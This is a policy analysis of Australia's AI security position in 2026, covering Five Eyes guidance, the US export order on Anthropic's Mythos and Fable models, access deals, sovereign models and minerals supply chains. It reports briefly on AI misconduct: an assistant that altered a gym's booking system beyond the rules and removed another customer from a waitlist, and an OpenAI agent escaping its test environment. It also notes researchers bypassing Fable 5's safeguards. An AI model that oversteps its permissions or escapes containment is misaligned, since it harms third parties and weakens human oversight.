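In August, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a smaller case, in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. A day later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the case to explain the joint guide's warning about agents that find loopholes, and advised individuals to review and approve what their agents do. The incident was trivial, but the customer who lost a place on the list had never agreed to deal with an agent.

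Later that month, ASD and the Australian Institute of Company Directors advised boards to treat foreign ownership and control of their AI suppliers as a cyber risk in its own right. iTnews' *Foreign control of AI vendors a board-level risk, ASD says* notes that the advice gives no reason but came after the American order restricting Anthropic's models. ASD can evidently share threat information with American agencies while advising Australian companies to plan for losing American products.

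### The ministers' meeting in August 2026

Security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026, in a meeting chaired by Australia. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, told reporters that AI's growing capacity to cause harm had dominated the talks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*. The ministers' 2024 statement, Five Country Ministerial (2024), had already included a section on AI's national security risks.

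The official text, Five Country Ministerial (2026), has three short paragraphs on AI and national security. The ministers committed to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models" to support innovation and strengthen cyber security. They discussed which characteristics of a model might justify extra government scrutiny, and they shared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis.

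The promise of access, made two months after the American directive, is the most significant part for Australia, but the text does not specify which models, which users or how soon. The American minister present, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin, oversees CISA but not his country's export controls, so his agreement does little to restrain the officials who run them. The ministers also did not publish a list of the characteristics they discussed. A shared list could be useful because it would give the five governments a common point at which to ask a developer for more testing, and it would strengthen Australia's case for seeing the results.

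### Do organisations follow the advice?

No published survey or audit appears to measure how many organisations follow the joint AI guidance, which is a serious gap after three years. As far as the public record shows, the agencies do not know how many companies have given their AI agents separate identities or kept those agents out of their logs.

The indirect evidence is mixed. ASD's specific warnings do prompt action. In the year to June 2026 it notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times, almost 80% more than the year before, and Martin reports that these notifications helped victims identify more than 360 incidents. One alert in May, about flaws in web hosting software, went to 340 organisations and helped confirm more than 60 incidents. The affected organisations must at least have read the alert and checked their systems. But a warning about the recipient's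 own software is much easier to act on than a long guide to AI agents, so these figures are weak evidence of whether organisations follow the guides.

Older advice on basic security has a less encouraging record. In May 2026, Home Affairs told government agencies to fix basics that iTnews describes as "long-neglected". If government bodies were slow to follow ASD's simpler advice on matters such as software updates, small companies are unlikely to have adopted its more demanding advice on AI agents. Markowski reports that ASD is also retiring the Essential Eight, its best-known list of security measures, which Home Affairs was still recommending in May. The change may be sensible, but it will make progress harder to compare from year to year.

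A short, useful survey could ask organisations how many agents they run, how many of those can make changes without a person's approval, and whether anyone has tried switching an agent off. The two governments could put the same questions to Australian and American utilities, which would also show whether co-signing a document has any effect in both countries.

### Can voluntary advice keep up?

Critics doubt that guidance can keep pace with the models. In April 2026 many Australian companies were worried about the possible release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, told Information Age that they were worrying about the wrong thing, because publicly available models could already do similar things with the right software around them. Most of the security chiefs he briefed thought they had 12 to 18 months to prepare.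 O'Reilly sells security services, so he has a commercial interest in companies treating the threat as urgent, but ASD later moved towards his view. It made the point prominently about three months after he did, in a July notice on "harnesses", the software that lets a model plan, use tools and check its work. The notice described harnesses as an increasingly important part of AI-enabled security.

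In June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months, but that the best defences change more slowly than the threats. They asked leaders to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, tighten access, and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of these steps is new. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate likewise described its advice on frontier models as "largely unchanged". Home Affairs had gone further in May and told government bodies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

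This is a good argument about attacks from outside. An unsupported server is a weak point whether a person or an AI finds it, and replacing it helps against both. But if an attacker needs only hours to exploit a flaw, a hospital that installs updates monthly is exposed for most of the month, and repeating the advice won't give it the staff to install them faster.

The argument is weaker for an organisation's own agents, where the basics are still being worked out. According to the joint guide, agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and methods for testing them are immature. The agencies therefore advise keeping agents away from important tasks for now. This conflicts somewhat with their June statement, in which they urge organisations to build AI into their security operations because attackers already use it. A security agent often needs deep access to be useful. Organisations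 could follow both pieces of advice by having agents search for problems and people make the changes, but they would lose some of the speed that defenders wanted.

Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Five Eyes Alliance Declares AI Is the Best Way to Combat Increasingly* raises a different objection, that advice to defend with AI leaves Australia reliant on models the American government controls. The agency heads issued their statement in the same month as the American directive. An Australian company that had followed the agencies' advice by building its defences around one of the suspended models would have lost those defences overnight. Companies can guard against this by keeping a second supplier or an open model ready and making sure their essential defences work without AI.

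A law that prescribed technical settings for agents would probably be out of date before it took effect. Governments could leave technical detail to guidance, which ASD can revise in weeks, and make compulsory the duties that would make sense whichever model comes next. These include naming a responsible executive, keeping logs, and reporting incidents, which Australia has already agreed to consider making compulsory.

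## Access to restricted American models in 2026

Anthropic chose to make Australian organisations wait about eight weeks in 2026 to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Ten days after they got access, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two newer models. It withdrew the order 18 days later. Australia has no binding agreement on access with Anthropic or the US government. Australian officials and commentators disagree about whether to negotiate one, build Australian models, or do without American AI in the few uses that matter most.

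### April to July

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It considered the model too powerful for public release and offered it through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers do. Information Age reported that, until June, only the American and British governments and around 50 mainly American companies and organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access. Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them access. Meanwhile, Australian cyber officials and financial regulators were warning local organisations to prepare for the model.

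On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Existing members had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic confirmed that the new members included Australians but did not name them. ASD said the expansion covered both the Australian government and private companies. The *Financial Times* reported that access now extended across the Five Eyes countries, according to The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic's restricted AI model*.

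On 9 June, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing members could use it. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, which was Saturday morning in eastern Australia. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model unless Anthropic obtained a licence. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

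Much of the Australian coverage ran these three models together, though the order affected them differently:

| From (2026) | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US and UK governments, about 50 mostly American organisations | Not released | Not released |
| 2 June | About 200 organisations, some Australian | Not released | Not released |
| 9 June | No change | Anyone | A few Glasswing members |
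| 12 June | No change | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | No change | Nobody | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | No change | Anyone | Approved US organisations, with foreign members to follow |

Most affected Australians lost Fable 5, which they had been able to use for only about three days. Few could have built anything important around it in that time, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that all its other models would keep running. A hospital that already used Claude could go back to the model it had used the week before. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at the Queensland University of Technology, are right that researchers and clinicians lost the new model with no warning and no backup plan, but the shutdown would have done far more damage a year after release.

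Australia's cyber defenders probably lost less than the headlines suggested. Information Age reported that Washington had "pulled the plug" two weeks after Australian agencies gained access to Mythos. But those agencies had been promised Mythos Preview, which the order did not name, and any already using it should have been able to continue. They may have lost Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not said whether any Australian organisation had it before 12 June. No Australian agency or company appears to have published an estimate of the harm.

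### The order and its conditions

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence without first publishing a rule. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
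- The Export Administration Regulations allow Commerce to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members think it lacks that power now. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered all foreigners. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Commerce also can't easily defend the letter as a control on the code a model might write, because the letter names the models and not any dangerous output.

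Members of Congress raised similar questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), asking whether the department had followed the 2018 law's interagency and public notice process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The order's withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide, in which case the power would remain available and untested. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expect that Washington would change the regulations if it lost such a case, so a court victory might not protect Australians for long.

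The department was concerned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

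Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic recorded in his letter: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic separately promised the US government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. None of the published commitments guarantees access for allies.

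### Why Anthropic could not check citizenship

Cloud services hold quite a lot of information about their users, but rarely their citizenship. When someone in Brisbane sends Claude a question, the request includes an IP address, which gives an approximate location. The account may also include an email address, a payment card and a billing country, but none of these establishes the person's citizenship.

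Blocking users by location would have stopped an American working in Sydney, who was entitled to use Fable 5 under the order, and admitted an Australian working in San Francisco, who was not. Users can also appear to be in another country by using a virtual private network, which routes their traffic through a computer there.

Business customers make the problem harder. A bank may send requests from thousands of employees through one account, and a software company may build Claude into a product used by people Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic would have needed each of these customers to check its own users' papers, and according to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

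Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that nobody can enforce a nationality rule on these services, which seems too strong as a general claim. Banks check identity documents, and an AI company could do the same with enough time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. But passport checks for hundreds of millions of people would be expensive and intrusive, and many would switch to other services.

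Commerce found a simpler method two weeks later. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* reports that Commerce's letter of 26 June allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic then had to identify a limited number of organisations rather than millions of people. As a result, an Australian engineer at an approved American company could apparently use Mythos 5 before ASD could.

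### Access since July

Foreign organisations did not immediately regain access to Mythos 5 when the export controls ended. Anthropic no longer needed a licence after 30 June, but it said it was still coordinating with the US government on giving the model to Glasswing's international members. Informal approval had partly replaced the licence. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) concluded that allies would have to get used to being trusted partners "only in some cases".

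OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without an export order. On 26 June, the company released it to about 20 companies approved by the US government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback, but its executives told WIRED that they could not explain how officials decided (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*). The executives expected the next group to include some international partners. The government cleared the model for public release on 9 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, so most Australians and most Americans waited 13 days.

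In August the administration completed a framework for "covered models", the ones it wants to see before release. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), so outside companies and allied governments can't check how it treats foreigners. In September Anthropic kept its two levels of access, releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cyber security and the life sciences (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)).

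Leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed a more formal arrangement at their summit in Evian, France, in mid-June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that several delegates raised an exemption for "trusted partners" with Lutnick at the opening dinner, and that the partners could be countries or companies. A list of countries could automatically cover an Australian start-up, while a list of companies would favour large organisations with staff in Washington. The G7 did not agree on a list at the summit, but French president Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks. Britain was reportedly asking for a list of approved countries at about the same time.

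No public list of trusted countries seems to exist, so Australia is not known to be on one. It is not a G7 member, and Reuters named no Australian among the leaders in its summit photograph. Anthropic has selected some Australian organisations as members of Glasswing, and ASD has good access to frontier models. Its director-general, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that the agency had "the most advanced frontier models available", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). She did not name them. The agency has probably had Mythos 5 or its successor, but the date it gained access is not on the public record.

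The delays so far are 56 days for Mythos Preview, about 18 for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6. A company imposed the longest delay, before any government order. An agreement with Washington that let developers choose their own first customers would therefore not have covered Australia's longest wait.

### The American case for restriction

The US government has good reason to worry about these models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than all but the most skilled human experts. If someone gets past the safeguards of a model with hundreds of millions of users, officials can't undo the attacks that follow, but they can restore a suspended service within days, which favours acting early on incomplete evidence. Anthropic objected to this order but accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal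 process.

There is also some logic to a worldwide rule, because a ban limited to hostile countries would be easy to avoid. A Chinese or Russian intelligence officer could open an account through a private network or a company registered in a friendly country. Mayer Brown finds the worldwide requirement unprecedented but accepts that public evidence supports concern about foreign military intelligence services.

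Intelligence agencies have another reason to limit foreign access to such a model. The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options* cites reports that the National Security Agency has used Mythos in offensive operations against foreign adversaries, and asks why a country whose companies were building superweapons would share them. When a foreign Glasswing member repairs a flaw, American spies can no longer use it. No American official has given that as a reason for the June order, and the United States also benefits when allies repair the software it shares with them.

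The order was poorly suited to the problem that Commerce identified, though. American criminals could exploit the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards as easily as foreigners could. If Anthropic had been able to check citizenship, the order would have left those criminals with full access and cut off Australian defenders who posed no particular risk. If Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners did not deny China that ability. Officials may have feared that a more serious bypass would follow, which would be a better argument for the order, but they did not publish evidence for it.

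Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the US government's changes of direction confused markets and did not improve security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, adds that restrictions push other countries towards open models, including Chinese ones, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. These are good reasons for clearer rules, but they don't show that the United States will, or should, give up the power to restrict access. A later model may be dangerous enough to justify an order like the one in June, and Australia's plans should allow for that.

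### Negotiating access

The United States Studies Centre has published two arguments for accepting that Australia depends on American models and negotiating the terms. Merchant sets two aims. Australians should have the same models that Americans can use at home, and American companies should reliably provide the computing needed to run sensitive systems in Australia. She would pursue these through three sets of agreements:

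1. With the US government, a Technology Prosperity Deal would name access to frontier AI as a priority and exempt Australia from export controls on models, following the precedent of the AUKUS exemption for defence goods.
2. With AI developers, agreements would promise new models on time, versions for classified systems and a price ceiling for Australian businesses.
3. With cloud companies, Australia would attach conditions on capacity, continuity and price to its approvals for new data centres.

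The agreements would cost little, but Merchant gives no total for the investments she thinks Australia needs to improve its bargaining position. Better terms would also lead Australian systems to rely more on American models, so a future shutdown would do more harm.

The main argument for negotiating is that there is no substitute for the restricted American models. In a United States Studies Centre commentary, *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI*, Shen (2026) points out that France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, South Korea, India and Switzerland have invested billions in domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models. An agency looking for malware needs the best model as soon as possible, because its opponents will use the best they can get.

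Two weeks before Shen's commentary, The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026) set out the main objection, that a foreign government can still cancel negotiated access. The article argues that Australia's minerals and sites are valuable but do not compel the countries that control the models to give anything in return. Bargaining with the minerals and sites also implies a threat to withhold them. Merchant rejects such threats, because Australia's value to Washington rests on trust, and wants Australia to become so useful that cutting it off would damage the United States. Such usefulness might deter a cut-off meant as pressure in a trade dispute, but probably not one made for American security reasons.

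The events of June also show a practical weakness in the proposed exemption. If Australia had held one on 12 June, Anthropic would have needed no licence to serve Australians. But it needed no licence to serve Americans either, and it still cut them off because it couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Australians would have been treated the same as Americans, as Merchant wants, but would also have lost access to the model.

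An exemption would be more useful if it came with a register of Australian organisations whose accounts Anthropic had already verified. ASD, the large banks and the water utilities could join it. With both the exemption and the register in place, they might have regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, at the same time as the approved American organisations. The agreement would also need to cover informal requests to developers, because such requests kept GPT-5.6 from most customers without any export control. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser whom Shen quotes, expects American licensing of AI models to be informal and to lack consistent rules.

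Shen's proposal is more modest and looks easier to obtain. She would ask for priority access for trusted allies, or for tiered access that gives security agencies and vetted organisations the most powerful models for defence. Independent experts, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, would help judge reported weaknesses in safeguards, so that a government blocks a model only on evidence others can check. Bradshaw has suggested that Australia might also use its own law to compel AI companies to give the government early access for testing. That could work for a company that wants to build in Australia, but a company could respond by releasing its best models there late or not at all.

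### Building Australian models

Articles in The Strategist propose different responses. The article on American restrictions recommends using Australia's advantages as a host for data centres to gain influence, then adding partnerships with Europe, Japan, South Korea and Canada as insurance. *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) goes further and recommends that Australia build and run its own model. The government would buy a large share in an Australian developer, become its main customer and require foreign data centre companies to reserve some of their computing power for Australian use.

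The article's example is Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. Its models are less capable than the leading American ones, but in December 2025 the French armed forces ministry agreed to use them across the defence establishment, provided that everything ran on French-controlled infrastructure. The article argues that a shutdown would then inconvenience France but not incapacitate it. It criticises Australia for keeping a strategic reserve of fuel but none of computing power.

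The article does not estimate the cost of an Australian version. France's AI programme, which covers much more than Mistral, has a target of €109 billion, or about A$180 billion. Shen cites a forecast that training a single frontier model will cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. Merchant cites a far higher figure of US$500 billion for frontier development, presumably because a company also needs data centres, staff and many experiments before the final training run. An Australian model below the frontier could cost much less than either figure, but the government would have to keep paying to update it.

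Merchant replies that a weaker model meets no real need. If Australia has access to the frontier, importing is cheaper than building. If it loses access, a model well behind the frontier can't replace what it lost. This argument is persuasive for finding new software flaws, where a weaker tool may miss flaws that an attacker's tool finds. It is much less persuasive for sorting forms or summarising medical notes, where last year's model would do nearly as well and a stoppage would be expensive. Shen opposes trying to compete at the frontier but accepts that domestic investment can improve choice, backup and skills.

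Australia could get a backup model without training one itself. An agency can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it on its own servers, where nobody can switch it off remotely. Axios reports that the unpublished American framework does not restrict open models after their release. Merchant warns that these models trail the most advanced ones and that developers may stop publishing good ones, but a copy already on an Australian server would keep working. Hyland-Wood and colleagues propose building public Australian AI on open models of this kind, and cite Switzerland's Apertus as an example. This approach gives most of the insurance called for in The Strategist at a fraction of the cost, though Australia would still need imported chips to run the model.

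The plan to reserve computing power is vulnerable in a different way if an American company runs the data centre, because the US government may be able to order the company to limit service there, regardless of Australia's contract. Merchant thinks Australian law and contracts would give the Australian government real means to resist, but no guarantee of winning.

The Australian government has so far preferred to add AI suppliers rather than use an Australian one. In July it added models from Google, Nvidia and others to GovAI, its AI platform for public servants (iTnews, *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*). A second supplier helps if Anthropic fails or raises its prices. But Google and Nvidia are also American, so adding them gives little protection against a US government order covering the whole industry.

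### Independence in the most critical uses

The Strategist's June article proposes a middle course between dependence on foreign technology and a full domestic industry. Australia would first decide which capabilities it must control, then direct its purchasing, investment and regulation towards those, and accept imported technology for the rest. The article does not list the capabilities or estimate the cost.

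Australia's Department of Defence already reasons this way. Its chief AI and information officer, Chris Crozier, told the September inquiry that the military could not rely on offshore technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". He wants the computing, software, data and decisions all based in Australia. The best argument for selective independence is that a few systems would cause most of the harm if they stopped, and protecting them costs far less than replacing an industry.

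But those systems may also need the best models. Shen names malware detection and battlefield support as uses where performance matters most. A military that insisted on Australian AI for these uses could end up with a system that nobody else can switch off but that loses to a better one. The Lowy Institute's *Why “Australian AIs only” is harder than it sounds* points out that a security marking can restrict a secret to Australians but doesn't settle who controls an AI capability built with that secret.

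Australia would benefit from separating systems that must never stop from systems that must be the best available. A payments network or power grid must keep running, so if it uses AI, it needs a version under Australian control or a manual method that staff have practised. An older model is usually good enough for this. The search for unknown software flaws needs the best available model. An 18-day interruption would seriously disrupt ASD's search, but ASD would still know about the flaws it had already found, and using a permanently weaker model could do more harm. Negotiated access to frontier models is therefore the better choice for that work. Some battlefield systems must meet both requirements, and Australia would have to pay the most for these.

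Merchant describes one possible arrangement for those systems, in which a developer physically transfers a closed model into a classified Australian facility. A copy on Australian-run hardware would keep working if a cable were cut or a sudden order blocked remote access. But it would become outdated as new versions were released, and each one would need another transfer and, if controls returned, possibly another licence. Australia would therefore remain partly dependent on the United States.

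Bradshaw told the inquiry that ASD's access relies entirely on a digital connection with the United States, and she wants models hosted in Australia to make that access more resilient. Local hosting would protect ASD if the connection failed. It would offer less protection against an American order if an American company still ran the servers, because the June letter covered transfers within a country as well as exports. Before paying for local copies, the government could ask each agency how long its essential work could continue without American AI, then test the answer by switching the model off for a day.

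## Minerals, chips and data centres

Australia can mainly offer the United States minerals and sites for data centres in return for AI. Since October 2025, it has signed a minerals agreement with the United States and, alongside other countries, two declarations on AI supply chains. The minerals agreement came with public money for particular plants. On the day it was signed, the two governments also promised a deal on AI, but they do not appear to have signed one. None of the texts Australia has signed guarantees it access to an American AI model.

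### From ore to model

AI developers depend on a chain of physical industries. Miners dig up ore, and refineries turn it into very pure metals and chemicals. Manufacturers use these to make chips, magnets, cooling equipment and batteries. Cloud companies install the hardware in data centres, where developers train and run their models.

| Stage | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Rich in lithium, rare earths and bauxite, a source of gallium | Imports all its supply of 12 critical minerals |
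| Refining | A few plants, with more planned | Cannot meet its own demand |
| Chips | Almost no role in AI chips | Designs the leading chips, which Taiwan mostly makes |
| Data centres | One of several large hosts in the Asia-Pacific | The largest host, but short of grid connections |
| Frontier models | None | All |

Refining is the weak point for the United States. A chip factory can't use raw ore, and China refines most of the world's rare earths and about 60% of its lithium. Merchant describes two ways China can exploit this. It can sell so cheaply that refineries elsewhere close, or it can stop selling, as it did with gallium in December 2024. China extended its export controls on minerals in October 2025.

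Australia's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve is meant to help both when cheap Chinese sales push prices down and when China cuts off exports. Suppose an Australian refinery needs US$400 a kilogram to cover its costs, but the market price falls to US$250 (both prices are invented). The Australian government would buy at US$400 and lose US$150 on each kilogram it resold. For a plant producing 100 tonnes a year, the annual loss would be US$15 million, which is affordable for a metal the world uses in small quantities. The same guarantee for lithium would cost far more. If China cut off exports, the government could buy any output that companies had not already sold and direct it to allies.

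### The critical minerals framework

Donald Trump and Anthony Albanese signed the critical minerals framework at the White House on 20 October 2025. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Historic critical minerals framework signed by President Trump and Prime Minister Albanese* says each government will take measures to provide at least US$1 billion over the following six months towards a US$8.5 billion list of projects in the two countries. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Closes Billion-Dollar Deals with Australia* gives a larger combined figure, more than US$3 billion, and does not explain the difference. A joint group under the US energy secretary and the Australian resources minister is supposed to identify shortages and speed up deliveries of refined minerals.

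The promised money varied a good deal in firmness:

- **Gallium at Wagerup, Western Australia.** Australia offered up to US$200 million in equity on easy terms, and the US government also agreed to buy a stake. Each gets a right to buy some of the output. Japan had already paid half of the project's costs to date.
- **Rare earths at Nolans, Northern Territory.** Australia announced a US$100 million equity investment in a mine and refinery that should produce 5% of the world's rare earths.
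- **American export finance.** The US Export-Import Bank issued seven letters of interest worth more than US$2.2 billion. Such a letter is an early step, and the bank can still decline to lend.

The six months ended in April 2026, but governments can meet a financing target long before a plant opens. In August, Merchant still listed Wagerup's gallium as projected supply for 2028–29. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* points out that investments in minerals and chip factories take five to ten years by a conservative estimate, longer than the Trump administration has left. If Wagerup keeps to its schedule, it will reach full output around when the next president takes office. Equity and purchase contracts should survive a change of president better than a shared statement of priorities.

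### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The White House listed the promise of a Technology Prosperity Deal last among the results of Albanese's visit, after pension fund investments, beef and a lunar rover. It attached no sum or deadline to the promise. Merchant infers from the rest of the package that Australia got into the negotiation because of minerals and defence, which is plausible.

Australia and the United States were still negotiating a Technology Prosperity Deal in August 2026, and a later news search found no sign that they had finished. The United States already had such deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, and it signed another with Finland in October, as AiSeek's *US and Finland sign Technology Prosperity Deal spanning 10 named technology priorities* (2026) reports. The Finnish priorities include shipbuilding and Arctic technology, so the United States is evidently willing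 to adapt the deal to its partner. It is unclear why Australia is taking longer.

The British deal of 18 September 2025 is the best guide to what Australia might get. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. On AI, the two governments intend to:

- run joint research programmes through bodies such as NSF, and give researchers access to computing power;
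- promote exports of American and British chips, data centres and models;
- support "pro-innovation" AI policy;
- develop the partnership between CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, including work on test methods, a better understanding of the most advanced models, and staff exchanges.

The deal creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. A group of ministers would meet within six months after it takes effect, and officials would review progress every year.

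Either government can leave the deal between the United States and Britain by giving notice, with a wait of 180 days if they can't agree on a date. The United States could also halt cooperation on AI much faster by deciding that Britain was moving too slowly on trade, because the deal takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. It suspended the deal in December 2025 over trade issues unrelated to AI. If Australia gets a deal without that condition, the United States would lose that excuse, though it could still leave after 180 days or do very little.

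A close copy of the British text would help Australian researchers and model testers by supporting new joint grants and a formal link with CAISI. It would do less for Australia's access to models, because the British deal promotes exports of American AI but does not promise Britain new models at the same time as Americans or exempt it from export controls. Merchant's proposed exemption for Australia would go beyond the British text and would probably be harder to get than the rest of the deal.

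### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* notes that there were earlier American coalitions on supply chains. Pax Silica covers more than minerals. The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* considers this breadth its main strength, because demand for computing creates demand for mining, water and labour.

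*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, consists almost entirely of shared beliefs and encouragement. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology. They encourage partnerships at every stage of the supply chain, including "frontier foundation models". They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.

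Six months later, the US order on Anthropic's models shut out citizens of the other six signatories. The US government broke no legal promise, since the access clause commits signatories only to "endeavor", and Australian Mining's *Australia signs key declaration bolstering importance of critical minerals* had correctly described the declaration as non-binding. But the order is the best available evidence of how little the clause restrains the US government when it is worried about security.

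The group had quickly grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by its second summit in June 2026, according to Bean in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. He reports the criticism that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but thinks it is the best-placed group of its kind. Canada's absence is a small advantage for Australia, because Canada offers many of the same minerals and data centre sites.

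Little of the group's money has been traced to a project. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate US$250 million in foreign assistance to the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A second scheme offers up to US$50 million per award for an AI system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Applicants had eight days in August to respond, and by mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had won an award. Neither scheme is an obvious source of money for a rich country like Australia.

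The most ambitious construction project linked to the group is a technology hub in the Philippines about the size of 3,000 football fields. It was still only a proposal in November 2026, when tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against it, according to Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*. Australian planners should take some notice, because large sites take longer to arrange than declarations. They need land, water and the consent of people who live nearby.

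### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the original seven signatories, joined by India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Most members of the wider group did not sign. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes a common framework for deciding what the countries should protect.

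The framework has two categories. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials and knowledge that could give a hostile country military, intelligence or economic advantages. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms whose disruption would do serious harm. A frontier model's trained parameters seem to fit the first category, and an Australian data centre running the model could fit the second. The ten governments have not published a list of specific items, so each can still interpret the categories for itself.

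They also proposed five working groups:

1. "pro-innovation" policy;
2. the adoption of AI in important industries;
3. cooperation across the AI supply chain;
4. "safe harbours" and supply chain security hubs;
5. AI security and resilience.

IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026) lists the same five subjects but gives no members, budget or timetable. The rest of the declaration is about theft, sabotage and hostile control, so the security group will probably deal with protecting chips, models and data centres from attackers, and much less with whether the models behave safely. Australia could ask it to cover both, because an AI agent that escapes from its test environment, as OpenAI's did in June, can damage infrastructure even when no hostile state is involved.

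The signatories promised to enforce their own policies more strongly, which could eventually mean stricter export or investment rules in Australia. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) confirms that they have so far created no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like duties. The declaration is more specific than its predecessor because it provides definitions and forums for working on them. It was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, so the lack of results by then is not evidence of failure.

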